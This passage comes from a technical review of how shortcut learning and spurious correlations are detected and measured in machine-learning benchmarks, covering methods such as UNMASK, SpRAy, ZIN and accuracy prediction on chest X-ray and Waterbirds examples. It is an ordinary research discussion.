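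The team then tested 15 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. On the 124 original photographs, the best scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. Such low scores are less surprising given that the team chose questions a strong model had got wrong, since models often make the same mistakes. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on questions it had answered wrongly during selection, so it didn't repeat all of those errors.

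On the generated images with misleading features, the models scored 23% to 51%, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The team attributes the difference to those features. However, the ordinary questions used real photographs and had different content, so the generated images without those features would be a better comparison.

Training on some of these shortcuts helped with others. After one model trained on generated images, its accuracy on photographs with unfamiliar shortcuts rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The team thinks the model learned to look at the whole scene. It may also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is usually wrong on this benchmark but usually right elsewhere. A set of discovered failures can therefore be exploited in the same way as VQA-CP.

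Starting the search from errors has a more basic limit for judging a test set. A shortcut that gives the right answer on every question in the source benchmarks causes no errors, so the search misses it.

### Blurring images to find the exceptions

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a way to find examples that go against a shortcut without knowing what the shortcut is. After a network has trained long enough to fit nearly all its training images, it should classify most of them by a shared rule, such as going by the background. It can't use that rule on the exceptions, so it has to memorise them one by one. Kumar expects memorised answers to be more fragile, so he blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes.

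He tested this on Waterbirds and used the group labels only to check the result.

| Training images | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method found 70% of the exceptions. Only 169 of the 462 images it flagged (37%) were exceptions, but exceptions make up 5% of the full training set. When Kumar retrained the network with the flagged and unflagged images of each class weighted equally, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. With the true group labels, it reached 85.8%.

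The evidence comes from one run on one dataset, and Kumar did not compare different amounts of blur. Waterbirds may suit this method particularly well, because blur removes the fine details of a bird but leaves the colours of the background. If the shortcut were a thin tube or small lettering, blur would remove it and leave the larger shapes. The flagged images might then be the ones where the model uses the shortcut.

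The explanation also applies only to training images, since a network hasn't memorised images it has never seen. To judge an OOD test, a tester would have to work out what the flagged training images have in common and check whether the test contains enough similar cases. *UNMASK* at least provides code that a tester can run on any new text.

### How well discovery works when the answer is known

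A discovery method is easiest to judge on data where someone already knows the shortcut. CivilComments has labels for eight groups of people that a comment may mention. *UNMASK* didn't use the labels, but the cues it found included words for every group except men and women. On MultiNLI, it found the word-overlap and negation cues that earlier researchers had described.

These results are encouraging, but both datasets are well known. The training data of the language model that proposed the cues may well have included descriptions of these datasets' shortcuts, which wouldn't help with a new dataset.

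The team also used the CivilComments cues to define groups for retraining BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that earlier work had reached with hand-labelled groups. Simple word statistics gave 68.2% after the same screening. But with a different training method, a plain list of single words reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for *UNMASK*'s cues. Better accuracy after retraining is therefore only indirect evidence that a search has found the right shortcuts.

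Image methods have had a harder independent test. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy starts with heatmaps showing which parts of each image influenced the model's answer, and groups similar heatmaps together. A person then inspects each group to see what the model relied on.

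The study used nine versions of five datasets. In eight versions, the shortcut agreed with the label for 98% of the images in one or both classes, leaving only 10 or 20 exceptions among 1,000 images. The last column below is calculated from the published group sizes and accuracies.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Exceptions | Flagged as exceptions | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, exceptions in both classes | Background brightness | 20 | 21 | 19 |
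| Squares, exceptions in one class | Background brightness | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling faces, both classes | Strength of a watermark | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Camelyon17, one class | Colouring from each hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 239 | 237 | 162 |

SpRAy did very well on the artificial squares, but in the worst group of smiling-face images, only 20% of the labels were correct. Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels for the four versions not in the table, including both versions of a hair-colour task where gender was the shortcut.

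Even in the successful cases, the researchers marked the groups by hand after trying many settings, because automatic grouping almost never worked. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have obtained the same results. But the tiny number of exceptions made the task unusually hard, and SpRAy might do better on larger datasets.

In some of the failures, SpRAy grouped images by a feature other than the planted shortcut. This was a black bar that happened to appear in only one class of Camelyon17's tissue images, and often the background colour in the hair-colour images. Both may be real shortcuts that the researchers hadn't intended, but the study couldn't check because the data had no labels for them. Scoring a method by whether it finds one planted shortcut can therefore count a genuine discovery as an error.

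Looking inside a model doesn't avoid these difficulties. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common problems with the internal features that researchers identify. Changing a feature may affect several behaviours at once, the same change may have different effects on similar inputs, and several features may seem to explain the same behaviour.

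They illustrate the last kind of ambiguity with a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. One of its neurons becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and researchers can't tell which from the training data. Similarly, if every collapsed lung in a dataset has a tube, a feature that responds to those images could represent the collapse or the tube. To interpret the feature, researchers need images that show one without the other.

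### How many shortcuts remain

The number of shortcuts a search finds is weak evidence of how many exist. *UNMASK* found ten on MultiNLI because it was set to keep ten. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* found 124 using one model's errors and a cut-off of 30 points, and a different model or cut-off would have given a different number.

Each method also misses some kinds of shortcuts. *UNMASK* can find only patterns that fit in a line of code, which excludes most shortcuts based on topic or style. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* works only on features that a language model can name and an image generator can draw. Kumar's method can't find a shortcut that always gives the right answer in the training data, because it relies on exceptions to the shortcut.

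Testing a search on shortcuts that someone has planted or labelled is one way to estimate what it misses. *UNMASK* found six of eight such shortcuts. If those eight were typical, it would find about three quarters of the shortcuts in a dataset, but with so few cases the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 97%. The eight are also all mentions of different groups of people, which are too similar to represent everything else a model might exploit.

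Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. A tester could estimate the number of shortcuts in a benchmark the same way, by running two searches. If one finds 10 shortcuts, the other finds 12, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 12 / 6 = 20, of which the searches have found 16. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every shortcut is equally easy to find. Two searches that ask a language model for suggestions will tend to find the same easily described shortcuts, so their overlap will be large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any shortcut that neither search can detect.

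## What scores alone cannot show

Even after a search shows that a model depends on a cue, a person has to decide whether the cue belongs to the task. A tester has to make the same kind of decision about a whole benchmark and can't make it from model scores alone.

### The same scores in two situations

In the two-feature example, model A uses only feature one and model B uses both. On a test that removes feature two, A scores 84.1% and B scores 76.0%.

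If feature one is the edge of the collapsed lung and feature two is the chest tube, this is a good test, because the model that relies on the tube ranks second.

But feature two could also be a second sign of the disease. Lung tissue normally leaves fine markings on an X-ray, and these are missing beyond the edge of a collapsed lung. Suppose the test images come from a poor scanner that never shows these markings, so their absence no longer indicates disease. B still scores lower, even though it is the better model for ordinary X-rays because it uses both signs. The test would then measure which model performs better on poor images, not whether either relies on a shortcut.

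The scores are identical in both situations, and so is anything calculated from them, such as a drop in accuracy, a correlation across models or Kendall's tau between two tests. Adding the data to the calculation doesn't help, because the numbers in the data stay the same when feature two means something else. K, OODSelect and the estimated correlation shift would therefore give the same results in both situations. Any rule based only on these numbers must give the test the same grade in both, and that grade will be wrong in one of them.

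So a tester needs some knowledge of the task that doesn't come from the scores, though not necessarily a list of shortcuts. A tester who knows only that the diagnosis should depend on the patient's body, and not on objects staff have attached to it, can count the tube as a shortcut, along with wires, metal markers and objects nobody has thought of yet.

Scores still show that B depends on feature two, whatever it is. If radiologists also score worse without feature two, it may be a legitimate part of the task. But this assumes that radiologists use the right evidence, and one who sees a tube may also take it as a hint.

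### Two explanations for the same training data

*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result about training data. In its example, the label and two features are each either 0 or 1, and half the data come from each of two sources. The table shows how often each feature matches the label under two possible explanations of the data.

| Explanation | Feature | Source 1 | Source 2 | Both sources pooled |
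|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature one is stable | One | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Two | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Feature two is stable | One | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | Two | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The pooled data are identical under both explanations. Both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only feature one matches in 11.25%, only feature two in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Someone looking at the pooled data can't tell the explanations apart unless they know which source each example came from.

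A general theorem establishes that any pooled data of this kind could also have come from another process with different stable features, including some that were unstable in the original process.

The team then built both versions with pictures of handwritten digits. In one, the label depends on the digit's shape, and colour is the shortcut, while in the other, shape and colour swap roles. The shortcut matches the label in only 10% of test examples.

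| Training method | Knows the sources? | Test accuracy, shape is stable | Test accuracy, colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF and EIIL are meant to avoid shortcuts without information about the sources. EIIL first trains a standard model and uses it to infer how to divide the data. This works if that model relies on the shortcut. When colour is the stable feature, the standard model already relies on it, and EIIL does much worse than chance.

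The theorem doesn't apply directly to a benchmark with a separate, labelled test set, because the tester knows each example's source. That knowledge can reveal which relations are stable, but not which features belong to the task, since tubes may accompany collapsed lungs equally often in both hospitals.

Another experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that the extra information need not name the shortcut. Their models predicted whether a celebrity was smiling, and gender was the shortcut. Their method, ZIN, uses additional labels to divide the training data into groups where the features relate differently to the answer, then penalises unstable features, much as IRM does. In the least favourable test condition, standard training and ZIN with one additional label both scored 47.6%, but ZIN reached 63.5% with four labels and 67.3% with seven. None of the seven was gender, though some, such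 as blond hair, are related to it. IRM, which did use the gender labels, scored 75.0%.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

A tester can use a benchmark's labels to measure how accurate a model is on that benchmark. The tester usually also wants to know how accurate the model will be in use, where there may be no labels to check against.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even perfect knowledge of the labelled data and the new, unlabelled inputs isn't enough to work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on those inputs. Doing so also requires assumptions about what has changed, and these must determine how likely each label is for each new input.

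An invented example shows how much the assumptions matter. Half of the patients in the labelled data have a collapsed lung. A tube is visible in the images of 80% of these patients and 10% of the others, so a model that predicts a collapsed lung whenever it detects a tube is 85% accurate. In the new hospital, 66% of the unlabelled images show a tube.

| Assumption about the new hospital | Model's accuracy there |
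|---|---|
| Collapsed lungs are as common as before among images with a tube, and among images without one | 86.5% |
| Tubes are as common as before among patients with a collapsed lung, and among patients without one | 82.0% |
| Tube and diagnosis are unrelated, and half of the patients have a collapsed lung | 50.0% |

All three fit the unlabelled images equally well. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can be right under both of the first two kinds of assumption.

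Predicting accuracy on new data can still work well when the assumptions hold. One method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), sets a confidence threshold so that the share of in-distribution examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The predicted accuracy on new data is the share of new examples above that threshold. For one network, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected and stylistically different versions of ImageNet. The average error was 18.3 points on one set of images with unfamiliar subtypes of each class.

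*ODP-Bench* tested ATC and nine other methods on three datasets with strong shortcuts, using only each dataset's worst group as the test, such as waterbirds on land for Waterbirds. It scored each method by the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual performance across models. Only one method exceeded 0.7 on Waterbirds, none did on CelebA, and a different one did on the chest X-rays in CheXpert. One suggested reason is that models trained on CelebA are very confident when they wrongly classify blond men as not blond, so confidence no longer indicates accuracy.

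Some of the failures also have a simpler explanation, which is that every image in a worst group has the same label. The method COT compares the mix of labels a model predicts with the mix in the validation data. A perfect model would label every image in the Waterbirds test a waterbird, and COT would rate it badly because that is very different from the validation mix. This probably explains COT's correlation of -0.96 on that test, which means it ranked the models almost exactly backwards.

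To check whether tests with a single label cause the failures, *ODP-Bench* ran five methods that don't need varied labels on one category of PACS at a time. The last column below averages the five methods' published results. The averages for the full datasets are calculated here.

| Test | Labels in the test | ATC | Average of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, all categories | Seven | 0.71 | 0.72 |
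| PACS, one category at a time | One | 0.74 to 0.88 | 0.64 to 0.79 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | One | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| CelebA, worst group | One | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| CheXpert, worst group | One | 0.05 | -0.50 |

Having a single label therefore doesn't break these five methods on PACS, which makes shortcuts a more plausible cause of the other failures. But the methods already worked on PACS, and nobody removed the shortcut from Waterbirds, CelebA or CheXpert to see whether the predictions improved. Each of those three tests also has fewer than 700 images and only 30 models. With 30 models, a correlation has to be above roughly 0.36 or below -0.36 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

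### Deciding what belongs to the task

Researchers call correlations spurious for different reasons. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) counted how many of 287 papers used each reason. A paper could count under more than one.

| A correlation is spurious if... | Papers |
|---|---|
| It doesn't hold in new data | 126 |
| It isn't relevant to the task | 104 |
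| Using it causes harm | 80 |
| A person wouldn't use it | 53 |
| It isn't causal | 12 |

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user wants. Formal definitions can hide the decision about what counts as spurious. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), for example, begins its definition with a spurious attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label, which assumes someone knows which attribute that is.

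Someone judging a benchmark has several kinds of knowledge to draw on, each of which can be mistaken.

A tester may know which parts of an example the answer should depend on. Partial-input baselines rely on this knowledge, and so does Waterbirds, where the background should not affect the answer.

The assumption can be too strict. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a fish, labelled only with the fish's species. The angler is irrelevant to that label but essential to understanding the picture. They also cite a study that classed flowers as spurious for recognising insects, because a flower isn't part of an insect. But someone trying to identify a blurred insect might reasonably look at the flower it is sitting on. One test is to show experts only the supposedly irrelevant part. If they do better than guessing and can give a good reason for their answers,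 that part may belong to the task.

It can also be too lenient, because a shortcut such as a chest tube may lie inside the relevant part. To detect this, the tester would need to compare patients whose lungs look alike but who differ in something else inside the chest.

A tester who can't name a particular shortcut may still know which changes to an input shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing an actor's name in a film review. This knowledge can cover a whole class of changes, such as any change to an X-ray outside the patient's body.

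An edit to an X-ray counts as changing the answer if a careful radiologist should change the diagnosis after seeing the edited image. If the standard were the actual state of the patient's lung, every feature of the image would be irrelevant, because no edit changes the lung. Erasing a tube shouldn't change the diagnosis, but painting lung markings into the space beyond the lung's edge should at least make the radiologist less sure.

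The assumption fails if an edit changes more than intended. To check for this, the tester can have experts label the edited examples without telling them what changed. The tester can also make a harmless edit of the same size, such as erasing a patch of background. If accuracy falls just as much, the models are probably reacting to traces of the editing rather than to the missing tube.

**Relations that hold in several places.** Comparing hospitals, years or groups of users can reveal which cues are stable. Lin and colleagues state what this requires. If Y is the label and Z is the information used to form the groups, then for the task features X_v and any grouping ρ(Z),

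H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v),

where H measures how uncertain the label remains. In other words, knowing the group must add nothing once the task features are known. In addition, each shortcut X_s needs at least one grouping for which

H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C,

with C above zero, so that its relation to the label visibly changes. Under their other assumptions, ZIN needs both conditions to find the right features.

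Labelling errors can violate the first condition. If one hospital mislabels 10% of its patients and another mislabels 25%, a perfect sign of the disease will match the labels 90% of the time at the first and 75% at the second, so it will look unstable. Having the same experts relabel a sample from each hospital would reveal these errors.

The groups may also help predict the answer. Lin and colleagues trained models to identify land cover from satellite data and tested them on Africa. Standard training gave 58.3% accuracy, grouping by climate gave 62.5%, and grouping by location gave 66.1%. They say grouping by climate helped less than grouping by location because climate itself helps predict land cover.

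The second condition fails if every hospital in the comparison treats collapsed lungs with tubes. The tube then looks as stable as the disease, and adding more hospitals of the same kind won't help. The tester needs X-rays from a place where the practice differs, such as an emergency department that takes them before treatment.

Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely specify where a correlation has to hold. No useful correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so if that were the requirement, all useful correlations would count as spurious. Researchers have to choose whether the new images should come from another city or another continent, and the result may depend on that choice.

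**Known shortcuts as a sample.** A benchmark that exposes the known shortcuts may still miss unknown ones. Even if the known shortcuts were a random sample of all shortcuts, a short list would prove little. If a benchmark exposes all five known shortcuts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of the rest it misses is still 45%. It would have to expose 59 out of 59 to bring that limit below 5%.

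The known shortcuts are unlikely to be a random sample of all shortcuts, because people find the ones that are easy to notice and describe. Even on SQuAD, where the five known shortcuts are similar, when each was hidden in turn, the other four were only enough to rule out the bad tests.

A harder check is to hide a whole type of shortcut, such as those based on word overlap, and see whether testers can still pick a good benchmark using the remaining ones. Before anyone discovers the next shortcut, testers can also write down which benchmark they expect to do best, then compare the prediction with the result.

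There is better evidence for using several whole datasets to predict a model's accuracy on another. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The best predictor of a model's accuracy on one OOD set was its average accuracy on the other OOD sets for the same task, ahead of ID accuracy. But datasets used this way may all contain the same shortcut.

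### When a correlation never fails

A cue that predicts the answer equally well in all the data a model will ever be given is arguably not spurious. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which are correlated because the phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the nights. Statisticians would call this correlation spurious because neither causes the other, but a model could still use the light to predict the tides fairly well.

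*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* attributes to Wenzel and colleagues the view that correlations which hold in aggregate are not spurious. In their main text, Wenzel and colleagues claim only that they never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose across their 172 pairs. They accept that such trade-offs may exist but suspect that they are uncommon unless someone chooses the test set to produce them. Later work found this trade-off on Camelyon17, one of their datasets, so it may be more common than their plots suggested.

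*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* replies that a correlation can hold overall and still harm particular groups. Its example is the link between gender and occupation, which can bias recommendation systems. If the link is common everywhere, it will appear in both the training and test data, and a model that uses it will seem to generalize well. People who don't fit the pattern will still get worse recommendations.

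The two-feature example shows the same thing without any change in the data. Model B makes fewer errors overall than model A, but it is wrong for 32.7% of the patients whose tube points to the wrong diagnosis, compared with 15.9% for model A.

This reply also depends on knowledge that the scores don't contain, because A does badly on one group too. When the edge of the lung is misleading, A is always wrong, while B is still right 67.3% of the time. So doing badly on some group isn't enough to show that the tube is the shortcut and the lung's edge isn't. Someone has to say which patients matter most for this use of the model, and why, and here the untreated patients are the obvious choice.

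The choice also affects which data count as the data in use. A hospital that uses the model to decide whom to treat first will apply it mainly to patients who don't yet have a tube. The correlation won't help those patients, however reliable it was in the archive.
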